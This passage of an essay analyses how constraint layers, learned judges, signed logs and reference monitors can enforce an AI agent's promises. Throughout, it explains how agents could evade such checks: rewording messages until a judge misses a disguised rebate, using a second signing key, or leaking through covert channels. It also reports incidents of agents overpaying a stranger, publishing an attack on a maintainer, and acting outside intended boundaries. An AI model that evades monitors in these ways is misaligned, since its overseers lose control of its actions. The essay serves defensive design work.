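### Secrets and facts the agent should ignore

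Suppose the seller's file on a buyer includes a note that the buyer is in a hurry, and the seller promises to ignore the note when setting its price. The seller's agent opens at 95. The trace of this run doesn't show whether the seller kept its promise, because the agent might have opened at 95 without the note. If the agent opened at 90 in a second run, identical except that the note was missing, that would be evidence that the seller broke its promise.

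*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of such requirements. An ordinary property can be checked on each trace separately, whereas a hyperproperty depends on the set of all traces a system can produce. Secrecy is the standard example, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been with a different secret.

For some of these requirements, two traces are enough to prove a breach. An engineer can combine two copies of the system into one, give them different secrets, and check that outsiders never see a difference, which is an ordinary safety property of the combined system. Other requirements allow the system to act at random, as long as any price it quotes to a hurried buyer could also have gone to a patient one. No finite set of traces can prove a breach of this kind of requirement, because a patient buyer might still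 be quoted the missing price in a later run. Finkbeiner (2025) surveys the languages for writing such requirements and the algorithms for checking and monitoring them in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*.

A layer could apply the two-copy test during a negotiation by running the policy with and without the note, using the same random numbers, and blocking any message that differs between the runs. But a buyer who noticed the silence could infer that the note had mattered. It is better to always send the message from the run without the note, which is equivalent to never showing the policy the note. "The policy never reads the note" is a safety property stricter than the promise. Schneider observed that monitors meant to prevent leaks generally enforce a stronger rule in this way. Under this rule, the agent can't use the note even for harmless purposes such as offering faster shipping.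 The policy might also guess from the buyer's own messages that the buyer is in a hurry, which hiding the note doesn't prevent.

Blocking more actions can even break a secrecy promise. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among the three unpredictably. The set of possible outputs is 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it reveals nothing about the secret. If a restriction removes the first two choices, the program always outputs the secret. A principal who adds a second layer to an agent therefore has to recheck any secrecy promise, but doesn't have to recheck a price floor.

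### Promises that depend on the other side's promise

Suppose the buyer and seller have agreed on a price of 80, and each must decide whether to perform without seeing what the other does. With the valuations of the running example, their gains are:

| | Buyer pays | Buyer doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller ships** | Seller +40, buyer +20 | Seller −40, buyer +100 |
| **Seller doesn't ship** | Seller +80, buyer −80 | Both 0 |

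Each side of the sale gains more by not performing, whatever the other does, yet both prefer a completed sale to none, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. The natural remedy is a conditional promise, "I will perform if you will", but such promises can be circular. If each side promises only to match the other's action, the promises are kept whether both perform or neither does, and nothing determines which will happen.

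*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of promises with no consistent outcome. Two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, so each price would have to be $50 below the other. The paper solves this by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment device, whose content is fixed in advance, instead of on the resulting action. If each shop promises to sell at $50 below the other's *posted* price, both sell at $450.

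*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) had already shown how software can do this. Each player submits a program that can read the other's program as text. For the sale, both could submit "If the other program is identical to this one, perform; otherwise, don't." When the texts match, the seller ships and the buyer pays. Neither side can do better by switching programs, because its partner would then not perform and it would get at most 0 instead of 40 or 20. The programs contain no loops, so they always reach a decision. But Tennenholtz notes that the computer running them need not have authority to carry out what they choose. For the sale, someone still needs custody of the payment and some control over the item.

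Constraint layers suit this scheme because the parties can agree on a short published program and each install it. Anyone can compare the two copies character by character, and the learned policies behind them can stay different and private. A computer could also compare two networks' weights, but networks from different companies will not match, and the mismatch is almost no evidence that they would behave differently in this sale. Even identical networks can act differently if their principals give them different instructions.

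Under exact comparison, one extra space in the buyer's copy stops the sale. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025), call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that simulate the other program and respond to what it does, so that programs that act alike are treated alike. This could bring back the circularity, with each program simulating the other endlessly. If each program performs without simulating the other in, say, 5 per cent of cases, the chain ends after about 20 nested runs on average. This is easy for two short programs, but simulating a rival's neural network would require its weights and its private instructions.

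Conditional programs don't determine the price. Tennenholtz proved that they can support any outcome that the players' independent choices can produce and that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. In the example, those outcomes include sales at 50 and at 80. If the seller submits the program for 80 and the buyer submits the program for 50, the texts differ and there is no sale. Kalai and colleagues extend the result to lotteries that neither side controls. For example, two sides can allocate an indivisible item by each submitting a sealed 1 or 2. One side gets the item if the numbers match, and the other gets it if they don't. Either side can make the odds even by choosing 1 or 2 with equal probability. Kalai and colleagues add that the parties would still need to talk beforehand to agree on the same contract.

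These results assume that each side can see the other's device. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the results to players with private information, such as a buyer whose valuation the seller doesn't know, by letting devices reveal information conditionally. In some of its examples, conditional disclosure makes efficient outcomes possible when unconditional disclosure does not.

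The theory also mostly concerns devices that choose their owner's whole strategy. Kalai and colleagues leave open what happens when a device only narrows the choices and the player decides the rest later. Most constraint layers work this way. Under a price floor, for example, the learned policy still decides whether to sell at all.

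## Does a rule about actions capture a promise about a bargain?

Suppose the seller's agent accepts an offer of 80, then sends the buyer a "loyalty rebate" of 25. The acceptance passes the price-floor check. The rule covers only acceptances, so it doesn't block the rebate, and the item has effectively sold for 55.

This is the semantic gap, the difference between what a rule requires of recorded actions and what the promise means in the world. The program has no bug, and a proof that it blocks every acceptance below 80 would be correct, but the seller has still sold below 80.

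### Ways round the floor

At a net price of 55, the seller gains 15 and the buyer gains 45, so both prefer the rebate to no sale. A buyer who knows that the layer ignores rebates can demand a larger one. Its best final offer is to pay 80 on condition that the seller returns 40, which leaves the seller with the same 40 it would have received without a floor. The buyer can therefore take the whole gain of 60 even when it is certain that the program is running.

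A weakness of rebates is that the buyer pays 80 first and must then trust the seller to pay the rebate. A seller that keeps the money has sold at 80, so the buyer needs a court, some leverage over the seller's reputation, or a third party to hold the money.

Concessions that arrive with the item avoid this problem. The seller can include an accessory worth 25, or ship a better model at the basic model's price. It can list a perfect item as damaged, since no floor applies to damaged items. It can also accept 80 payable in four years without interest, which is worth about 55 today at an interest rate of 10 per cent.

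When the buyer wants the promise kept, the gap between the rule and the promise hurts the buyer instead. A seller that promised to charge no more than 80 can keep to that price but ship a lower-quality item. A seller that promised not to sell the item to anyone else before Friday can still lease it to someone else for 99 years.

### What each extra clause costs

The obvious response is to add clauses. Each one closes a route and leaves a similar one open:

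| Added clause | Route it closes | What the layer must now read | A route still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract payments to the buyer within 90 days | The rebate of 25 | All outgoing payments | A rebate on day 91, or to the buyer's sister company |
| Subtract the list price of anything else shipped | The free accessory | Shipping records and a price list | An accessory with a list price of 1 |
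| Require full payment within 7 days | Interest-free credit | Bank records | Overpaying the sister company for some service |
| Check the model and condition by serial number | The better model, the false "damaged" label | Warehouse records | Free repairs next year |

An auditor could check the original rule by reading one field of one message. Checking the longer rule requires payment, shipping, bank and warehouse records, most of which the seller keeps. The auditor also has to consider how the clauses interact.

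The clauses also block honest transactions. Under the first, the seller can't refund 30 to a buyer whose item arrived broken. An exception for genuine refunds would reopen the original loophole, because somebody would have to decide whether the item was really broken.

It may be better to permit only one form of deal than to prohibit particular concessions. The layer could allow only the sale of a single catalogue item, with full payment at once and no other transfer to that buyer for a year. This program is shorter than the one with four clauses and harder to evade, because its author doesn't have to anticipate every way to disguise a concession. However, it gives the seller less flexibility.

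### The rule, the world and what joins them

Engineers who write software requirements have long faced this gap. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out the standard account in the 1990s, most fully in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). Zave sums up the paper's view of requirements by saying that the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) separates the machine that engineers build from the environment it is supposed to affect. A requirement is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the environment. A specification constrains only the events that the machine and the environment share, such as a button press or a message. Jackson adds that a specification must reduce to instructions to cause an event within a certain time, or to prevent an event, whenever some condition holds. The machine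 must be able to evaluate that condition from the history of shared events. A layer that blocks actions carries out instructions to prevent events.

The two are joined by assertions about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. With E for these assertions, S for the specification and R for the requirement, the engineer has to show that

E, S ⊢ R,

which means that R can be deduced from E and S together. For the price floor, the three parts might be:

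- R: the seller never gives up the item for less than 80 in total value.
- S: whenever a proposed acceptance has a price below 80, do not permit it.
- E: every sale goes through an acceptance message, the price in the message is what the buyer pays, and the seller gives the buyer nothing else of value.

The rebate leaves S true but makes the last part of E false, so R no longer follows. A buyer who reads the program checks only S, and a layer can follow its specification perfectly even when the specification is not enough to guarantee the promise.

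Jackson's example of a false link between record and world is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator showed only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. The price field similarly shows what the agent entered, but people take it to show what the buyer paid. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, recalls an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw in the rain. The braking logic may have been based on the assumption that the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving along the runway, which is false when the plane slides on water.

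In ordinary engineering, the environment, such as rain, mostly doesn't respond to the specification. A constraint layer's environment includes the learned policy and its principal, who can make the assumptions in E false on purpose. A seller's agent that would gain 15 from a false assumption has a reason to look for one. Van Lamsweerde notes that security requirements call for modeling malicious components in the environment, and asks how far to go, for instance whether the designer of a handbrake controller should worry about car thieves. The designer of a commitment has to model the person making it as a possible adversary.

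Van Lamsweerde also distinguishes physical facts from expectations, which are assumptions about people's behavior that the machine cannot enforce. "The seller pays no rebate" is an expectation. The designer can make it part of S by having the layer block rebate payments. Otherwise, the designer can leave enforcement to a court, or drop the expectation and promise less.

### Good faith and exploitation

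A list of clauses captures little of a promise to "bargain in good faith". The message "85 is my lowest price" is honest if the agent would refuse 84 and dishonest if it would accept 80. The record up to that point can be identical in both cases, so no condition on past events can distinguish them.

Jackson gives an example of the same difficulty. The owner of a lift wants it to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. The requirement is easy to write down, but no controller in an ordinary lift can satisfy it, because the buttons and sensors don't identify passengers. The owner would have to change the lift. Enforcing good faith would likewise require a sensor that shows what the agent would really accept, but the layer was supposed to make it unnecessary to read the policy in that way.

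Whether an agent has obeyed the rule "Do not exploit the buyer" depends on facts about the buyer. A price of 95 is ordinary for a dealer who knows the market, but it may be exploitation if the buyer wrongly thinks the item is rare and the agent encouraged the mistake. People also disagree about when hard bargaining becomes exploitation, so better sensors wouldn't settle every case.

A layer can enforce narrower substitutes for such a promise. It can keep an offer open until its stated expiry, and it can block any mention of a rival bid unless a signed bid is on file. If it has a clock and can send messages, it can also answer every offer within two days. An agent can comply with all these rules and still stall by asking for another document every two days.

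### A judge inside the layer

The usual remedy is to put a learned judge in the layer, either a classifier or a language model with written instructions. The judge checks the proposed message and the recent history against a question such as "Does this give the buyer something outside the recorded price?", and the layer blocks the message if the answer is yes. A judge can detect a rebate that the agent calls a "marketing contribution", and it can assess good faith to some extent. The layer can then express more kinds of promise, but it relies on a neural network, which it was meant to avoid.

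The buyer is still better off than with the policy alone. The judge has one narrow task, and nobody trained it to close sales. A third party can publish the judge and keep it fixed, and the buyer can test it on any number of disguised rebates before relying on it.

The policy writes the text that the judge reads. Suppose the judge catches 90 per cent of disguised rebates and the agent may reword a blocked message. If the misses are independent, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance that at least one gets through. Independence is doubtful, and the risk could be higher, because a wording that works once may work every time. Limiting the number of attempts reduces the risk. The judge's accuracy on other people's test messages is a poor guide to its accuracy on messages from an agent that is searching for wording it misses.

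Designers can also limit what depends on the judge. If the judge can only add refusals to those of a fixed rule, the proof about the fixed rule still holds, and the judge's mistakes can only block some sales or let through something the rule alone would also have allowed. But if the judge can grant exceptions, such as by deciding that a refund is for a broken item, the fixed rule is no more reliable than the judge.

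### Paying for breaches that show in the record

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces promises differently but has the same gap. The system pays the user when a record of the agent's actions shows a breach, rather than blocking any actions. It therefore enforces "keep the promise or pay", as when a seller who fails to deliver forfeits a deposit.

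The agent's provider writes each promise as a small program that takes a record of the agent's actions and returns "violated" or "satisfied". The provider deposits money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out under fixed rules. The smart contract also stores a cryptographic fingerprint of the promise, so the provider can't quietly change it. While the agent works, logging software records its tool calls, their results and any permissions the user gave. After each entry, the software sends the user a signed fingerprint of the log so far.

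A user who believes that the agent broke a promise files a claim and puts up a bond. The provider has three days to give the log to an independent verifier, who compares it with the fingerprints and runs the promise program. If the program finds a violation, or the log is missing or altered, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise the provider receives the bond. Hua and colleagues tested this with 16 claims on a live blockchain. In two of them, the provider had deleted a forbidden action from the log before committing the log to the blockchain, and only the claim that included the user's signed fingerprint succeeded.

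Such a scheme would help enforce the price floor by setting the buyer against the seller. If the promise program subtracts rebates, a buyer who has received 25 back can use the log to claim the payout as well. Any payout above 15 wipes out the seller's gain from a sale at 55, so the seller has reason to refuse the rebate unless the buyer can bind itself not to claim.

The scheme covers only what Hua and colleagues call objective promises, which a program can check. "Never send money to account 183509" is objective, while "never send money to people I don't like" is not. Hua and colleagues measured how many real violations such programs catch on three collections of test tasks. In AgentDojo, agents handle banking, email, Slack and travel while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. In τ³-bench, agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under a written company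 policy. ClawsBench consists of office tasks. Each successful attack in AgentDojo counted as a violation. For the other two collections, three language models labelled every run, and the study used the majority label.

They first ran the promise programs on the records the test systems already produced. Then they changed τ³-bench and ClawsBench to produce more structured records. In τ³-bench, for example, the agent could now request approval for an exact action and receive the answer as data. Previously, the customer typed "yes, go ahead" in the chat.

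| | Runs with a violation | Detected, original records | Detected, structured records | False alarms, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93%) | unchanged | 16 of 194 |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) | 1 of 53, both times |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3, then 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) | 20, then 22 of 298 |

Overall detection rose from 63.6 to 79.8 per cent of violating runs, while false alarms rose from 6.7 to 7.4 per cent. The whole change came from τ³-bench, because both totals use AgentDojo's original figures. AgentDojo supplies 60 per cent of the violations, so a different mix of tasks would have produced quite different totals. The τ³-bench comparison is also imperfect, because Hua and colleagues changed three sentences of the company policy to tell the agent about its new tools, and labelled violations against the new version.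 Even so, the rise from 18 to 60 per cent on τ³-bench is large, and most of it came from recording customers' approvals as data.

Many of the remaining failures are semantic. In 81 of the τ³-bench runs that the programs missed, the question was whether the agent had made up something it told the customer or had got it from the customer or a tool. Hua and colleagues conclude that a program can't settle this without trusted software to interpret the text, which in practice probably means a learned judge. Most false alarms had a similar cause. In one, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and typed her address in the request. The program flagged the email because her address wasn't in the structured list of permitted recipients.

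The labelling also provides a little evidence about learned judges. Two people checked 30 runs from each of τ³-bench and ClawsBench and settled their differences. The majority vote of three models (Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) matched their labels on 27 of the τ³-bench runs and 24 of the ClawsBench runs. But the models found only one of the five violations that the people found in the ClawsBench sample. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but the misses are still a warning, since these were strong models reading finished runs and nobody was trying to fool them. Errors in the labels also carry over into the detection figures for both benchmarks.

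The promise programs can check only what a tool call records. If an agent runs a shell command, a promise can require the user's approval of that exact command, but the program can't determine which files the command deleted. The scheme also assumes that the provider installs the logging software honestly and that the agent can't bypass it. A provider that knows how to trigger a violation could also do so in its own sessions and claim its own deposit before real users do.

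### Incomplete contracts, and what can be specified anyway

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) makes a more general argument that careful drafting can't eliminate gaps like these. It starts from the economist's ideal of a complete contract, which settles what each side owes in every possible state of the world. Real contracts fall short. People can't think of every case, and writing down the ones they do think of is expensive. Some facts can't be observed, or a court couldn't verify them at a reasonable cost. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later or prefer to let a judge fill it.

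Their example is a contract for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200. It looks complete, but neither side meant the buyer to pay for rotten peas, or the seller to owe peas after an unforeseen hurricane had destroyed the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the argument to the reward functions that developers use to train AI systems, and conclude that errors in specifying rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

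The argument seems at least as strong for constraint layers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays only for carrying boxes across a room. She walks round a vase that appears in her path, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom supply the missing term. A price check has only its express terms. A court that saw the rebate would probably treat the deal as a sale at 55, but the layer compares 80 with 80. If the layer also applied custom, the buyer could no longer verify it by reading a few lines.

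According to a result from economics, when a job has several parts, strong rewards for the part that is easy to measure draw effort away from the rest. This is a reason not to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. A hard floor probably has a similar effect on bargaining, because it fixes the one term that the layer measures and gives both sides a reason to haggle over quality, timing and extras instead.

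Another result concerns who should decide what a contract doesn't cover. A layer that forbids listed actions leaves all other actions to the learned policy, while a layer that permits only listed actions blocks the rest. A counterparty that wants to rely on the promise will usually prefer the second kind.

One reply to this argument is that a layer needs a good rule only for the clause it enforces, and banks and booking systems long ago reduced payments and reservations to a few well-defined fields. The AgentDojo results support this, since simple lists of permitted recipients and destinations caught 93 per cent of successful attacks. Some of the real incidents that Hua and colleagues reviewed also support it. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger tokens worth about $450,000 when he had asked for about $320, and a cap on payments would have flagged the transfer whatever the agent's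 reasons were. But another agent published an article attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code, and no promise program could have decided whether that article was defamatory.

The AgentDojo figure probably overstates how well the rules work. Hua and colleagues knew the attacks when they wrote the promises, and one promise forbids messages containing the specific phishing link that an attacker used. The attackers were also trying to get ordinary payments and messages sent, so they didn't need to disguise a payment as something else. A seller looking for a way around its own price floor would try that kind of disguise.

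The τ³-bench tasks are a harder test of the reply. Airline bookings and retail orders are very standard transactions, yet only 18 per cent of the violating runs could be detected from the original records. The bookings were easy to describe, but many of the broken rules concerned whether the customer had agreed and whether the agent had told the truth. The reply therefore works better for who pays whom, and how much, than for how the agent obtained the deal.

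A seller with one item and a buyer it will never meet again can come close to promising a true minimum price by adopting a rule that permits only a single cash sale and no other transfers. A wholesaler that deals with the same buyer every week would find this much harder, because a low price next week may be a rebate on this week's purchase.

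## When does the layer control everything the agent can do?

Even a rule that captures a promise exactly applies only to actions that pass through the constraint layer. If the seller's agent can complete a sale without going through the layer, the buyer can't use the price floor to infer the lowest price the seller will take. To prevent this, every action covered by the commitment must pass through the layer, a condition security engineers call complete mediation.

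### The reference monitor

The classic account of this condition is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine but did not stop an authorised user from writing a program to read other people's files. A learned policy is in much the same position as that user, because its principal gives it real access without being sure what it will do.

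Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements, and each becomes a question for the counterparty to a commitment:

| Requirement | The counterparty's question |
|---|---|
| Always invoked | Can any action that the promise covers take effect without the layer's check? |
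| Tamper-proof | Can the learned policy, or the principal, alter the layer? |
| Small enough to analyse | Can an expert examine all of the layer and everything it relies on? |

Anderson adds to the first requirement that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must itself meet the other two requirements. If the seller lets its accounting system issue refunds without a check, the buyer must examine the accounting system too. The first requirement also applies during start-up, maintenance and crash recovery, when people are most tempted to switch a check off temporarily.

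A layer that enforces a commitment is harder to make tamper-proof than the Air Force's monitor was. The Air Force owned the computer and wanted the monitor to work, so Anderson could leave the protection of buildings and communication lines to other measures. The seller, however, may own the machine that runs its price floor, and the buyer doesn't trust the seller. The layer therefore has to resist tampering by its owner or run on a machine that someone else controls.

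The layer has to be small because security errors stay hidden in normal use. If a mistake opens an unintended route, ordinary users won't try it, so somebody has to read the code to find the mistake. That is realistic only if the code is short. Engineers call the principle of keeping a protection mechanism small and simple "economy of mechanism". In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson takes "small enough" to mean that the mechanism can be proved correct.

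Testing is a poor substitute for verification. Anderson describes "tiger teams", groups of experts who try to break into a system. Every team he knew of at the time had succeeded, but he points out that if one failed, the system's security would still be unknown.

One of his examples is a Honeywell computer running an operating system called GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write files, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have solved this, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. A ten-line price check inside a large agent framework has the same problem if the framework can send acceptances without going through the check.

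Anderson also thought there was little chance of securing a system by adding protection after it was built, which sounds like an objection to wrapping a finished neural network in a constraint layer. I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶ ̶o̶n̶l̶y̶ ̶p̶a̶r̶t̶l̶y̶ ̶o̶n̶e̶.̶

The objection applies more to the network's surroundings than to the network itself, which can stay as it is. Someone has to make every account, key and tool that turns the network's output into actions depend on the layer.

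### The action checked and the action executed

A layer can approve one action while a slightly different one takes effect, even if no one is dishonest. For example, software between the layer and the buyer might convert the price into another currency incorrectly. The proof that the layer approves no sale below 80 would still be correct, but it wouldn't cover the message the buyer received.

The simplest remedy is for the layer to carry out the action itself, using the same copy it checked. The Airlock, the enforcement program that Ciliberto and colleagues describe, works this way, checking a request and then performing the call. Alternatively, the layer can sign the exact text it approved, and whoever carries out the action can refuse any text that doesn't match the signature.

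An approval can also be out of date by the time the action takes place. The lender's layer may approve a purchase when the balance is 70, but the purchase can break the promise if it goes through after the balance has fallen to 50. Each approval should therefore cover one action and expire if the facts behind it change.

### Exclusive credentials

A credential, such as a password, a payment token or a signing key, is what gets outside systems to act on an instruction. If the learned policy holds a working credential of its own, the layer controls only the actions that the policy submits to it. The guarantee then depends on the policy's compliance, which the counterparty could not verify.

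Rhodes and Kang (2026) formalize this condition in *Proof of Execution*. Their design, developed at the company AlphaBitCore, divides an agent system into parts with separate powers. An untrusted Planner, usually a language model, proposes actions. A Gateway allows or denies each proposal. An Effector carries out the allowed actions and is the only part with credentials to change anything. A Recorder signs a log in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so later alterations can be detected.

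The central result about credentials is that every lasting change has an earlier log entry if three conditions hold: only the Effector's credentials can make a lasting change, the Effector must get a signed log entry before each change, and nobody has stolen the Recorder's key. This follows because a lasting change has to go through the Effector, which can't proceed without the entry.

This matters because a log can't reveal its own omissions. Rhodes and Kang define a set of checks that a validator can run on the log, and then bound the chance that an attacker produces a log that passes them although the system broke one of its guarantees. In simplified form,

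P(false pass) ≤ P(cryptographic break) + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃.

A cryptographic break means a forged signature or two different records with the same fingerprint. The other terms cover deployment failures. ε₁ is the chance that a real change is missing from the log, ε₂ that an undeclared input influenced an action, and ε₃ that the log's clock ran out of order. Longer keys can make the cryptographic term negligible, but they don't reduce the other terms, which depend on how carefully the operator manages passwords, software and clocks. If the cryptographic term is one in a billion billion and there is a 5 per cent chance that some change is missing from the log, the bound is still 5 per cent.

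Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that, once they have chosen the assumptions, the proof is mostly a matter of adding up the ways things can go wrong. The separation is still useful to a counterparty, because a seller can truthfully advertise unbreakable signatures while saying nothing about who has the passwords. The bound has no term for theft of the Gateway's or the Recorder's signing key, which Rhodes and Kang assume doesn't happen.

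They tested a prototype on a single machine against two kinds of attack, writes that skipped the Gateway and tampering with the log, with 10,000 trials of each. The validator rejected every attack and accepted every unmodified log. As they point out, the design makes these rejections automatic, so the test confirms that the mechanism works as built but doesn't show that a deployment is secure. The writes that skipped the Gateway still appeared in the log, so the validator could detect the missing approval. It would have missed a change that left no entry, and only exclusive credentials prevent such a change.

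The checks added about 2.7 milliseconds per task. That was 66 per cent of the running time for the smallest task but only 4 per cent for a batch of 50 tasks in parallel. The delay would be barely noticeable in a negotiation between language models.

The result about credentials covers only changes inside a boundary that the operator declares. If a seller uses the design to enforce a price floor, and the boundary includes its own shop but not its marketplace account, the result remains true even if the item sells for 50 on the marketplace. In Rhodes and Kang's worked example, the Gateway approves a kind of action, fetching a market price. Approval to "accept an offer" would not enforce the floor unless it also specified the price.

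### Keeping the network out of the layer

The learned policy must also be unable to write to the layer's code, inputs or records. If it can change the code, it can choose its own rule, and the layer no longer guarantees anything. If it controls the inputs, it can make the layer apply the right rule to the wrong facts, so the lender's layer should get the balance from the bank. If it can edit the records, the layer can't reliably enforce rules that depend on history, such as a daily spending limit, and the counterparty loses the evidence of a breach. Rhodes and Kang warn that without this separation, the log is only the policy's own account of its behavior.

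Running the layer on a separate computer that accepts only fixed-format requests from the policy does much to ensure that the layer controls everything the agent can do. If the layer and the policy share a computer, the operating system has to keep them apart, so it becomes part of the trusted base, meaning all the hardware, software and people whose failure could break the guarantee. A buyer who has read ten lines of price-checking code may then also be relying on millions of lines of operating system code.

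The best-known attempt to remove that kind of doubt is seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating system core reduced to the few functions that need full control of the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's C code always follows a precise specification. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written in the processor's own instructions.

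According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's lines of C and was 200,000 lines long, or roughly 3,500 printed pages. That is about 27 lines of proof for each verified line of code. People wrote the proof, and a computer checked it. Designing, building, documenting and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, or one person-year for every 300 verified lines. Much of that time went into new research and tools, so a similar second project should take less work.

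Verifying the price check itself takes far less work than verifying the system it runs on, and one team can verify that system once for many users. This is a good reason to build commitment layers on a shared, public base instead of having each seller write its own.

Even so, the proof has gaps, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists. The proof assumes that the assembly code is correct, that the hardware works and that nobody has tampered with it. It doesn't cover the roughly 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. Klein and colleagues also had to assume that the compiler translated C into machine instructions correctly, but on some processors an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output.

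Some devices, such as certain network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor. The proof assumes that such devices are absent or well behaved, since one of them could overwrite the kernel. This is a problem of complete mediation inside the machine, because a verified check protects memory only from whatever has to pass through it. The proof that secrets don't leak also excludes timing, so a program might still infer secrets from how long something takes. This gap may matter if the agent has committed to keeping something secret, but not if it has only committed to a price floor.

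The 2009 proof also assumed a single processor. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes further work on multi-core machines, timing channels and assumptions about hardware. A seller who advertises a "verified kernel" should therefore say which version was verified, on which processor and with which devices attached. seL4's developers argue that a complete list of assumptions is an advantage because an expert can review a few specific points instead of the whole system. This seems right, although someone still has to review those points.

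### Other routes to the same effect

The remaining condition is that no other account, tool or channel can produce the effect that the layer is supposed to control. If one can, the layer's guarantee covers only one route to that effect, which can still occur by another. The agent may be able to get the same result as a blocked function through a general-purpose tool, a colleague who acts on its messages, or a subcontractor with its own account. In 2026, AI developers reported that agents had acted outside boundaries the developers believed were in force.

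This condition is the hardest to check because the buyer must rule out every way the agent could act without going through the layer, and inspecting the layer alone can't do that. A designer can make the task easier by starting with an agent that can do nothing and adding permitted tools one at a time. In Ciliberto and colleagues' system, the agent runs inside the Airlock and the contract's tools are its only channel to the world, so the reviewer has a finite list of tools to examine.

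In the Airlock example, a travel agent has to send a client's passport to a consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and never reveals its contents to the agent, which can only ask for it to be sent to an approved recipient. This works well for isolating the agent, but it doesn't isolate the travel agency that runs it. If the client had already emailed the agency a scan of the passport, the Airlock's control over its own copy would protect very little.

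A program can leak information through channels that nobody built to carry messages. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. He distinguishes three kinds of channel. The program may write to storage that an outsider can read. It may use a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its services, whose amount can encode a little information. Or it may use a covert channel, one not intended to carry information at all, such as its effect on the speed of a shared computer.

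Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. For the channels people do identify, he suggested letting the customer determine what goes into them. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from published prices. The customer can also determine the load on the computer, but this may slow the program down. Accepting some leakage and limiting its rate would slow it less.

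How much a covert channel matters depends on the promise. A leaked message doesn't transfer money or ownership by itself, so a price floor can survive a covert channel as long as nobody outside the layer holds a credential that could complete the sale. If somebody does, the message may be all that person needs. A promise of secrecy is easier to break. Revealing whether a buyer is in a hurry takes only one bit, so a limit of a few bits per sale gives no protection. Lampson also notes that a program that performs badly leaves evidence in its results, while a leak usually leaves none. A buyer who suspects that the agent revealed a secret may never be able to prove it, whereas a sale at 60 is itself evidence.

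His rules also require that if a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too. The same applies when an agent hands part of its work to a subcontractor.

### A second signing key

Suppose the seller's item is an internet domain name, and a registry transfers it to the recipient named in any validly signed instruction. The constraint layer holds a signing key and doesn't sign transfers for less than 80. It runs on a verified kernel on its own computer, and sends the exact instruction it has checked. The learned policy can't alter any part of the layer.

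The seller also keeps a second valid key, perhaps in case the layer's computer fails. The floor no longer binds the seller, who can use this key to accept a final offer of 60 without sending the layer a request. A buyer who knows about the key will offer 40, as if there were no layer, even though the proof of the layer's code is still correct.

More often the buyer will only suspect that there is a second key. The buyer respects a floor of 80 only if it is at least 2/3 sure that the floor binds. So even if it is certain of everything else, it won't respect the floor if it thinks the chance of a second key is above 1/3. For a floor of 95, the limit is 1/12.

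More work on the code doesn't help. Say the buyer is 99 per cent sure that the code is correct and puts the chance of a second key at 40 per cent. If the two are independent, the buyer's belief that the floor binds is 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. Proving the code correct would raise this only to 0.6, short of the 2/3 the buyer needs. Cutting the chance of a second key to 30 per cent instead raises the belief to 0.693, and the buyer offers 80.

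The seller can't easily prove that it has no other keys, but it can ask the registry to reject any transfer of this name that lacks the layer's signature. Any other keys the seller holds then have no effect. Instead of worrying about them, the buyer has to read the registry's rules, including what happens if someone reports a lost key and who can change the signature requirement. Those rules are public or at least finite, and the registry has no stake in the price.

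This solution depends on a gatekeeper handling transfers of ownership, as happens with domain names, shares and bank balances. Anyone with access to the seller's house can complete the sale of a piano kept there, so the seller would first have to move the piano to a warehouse that releases it only on the layer's instruction.

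## How can a counterparty check which layer is running?

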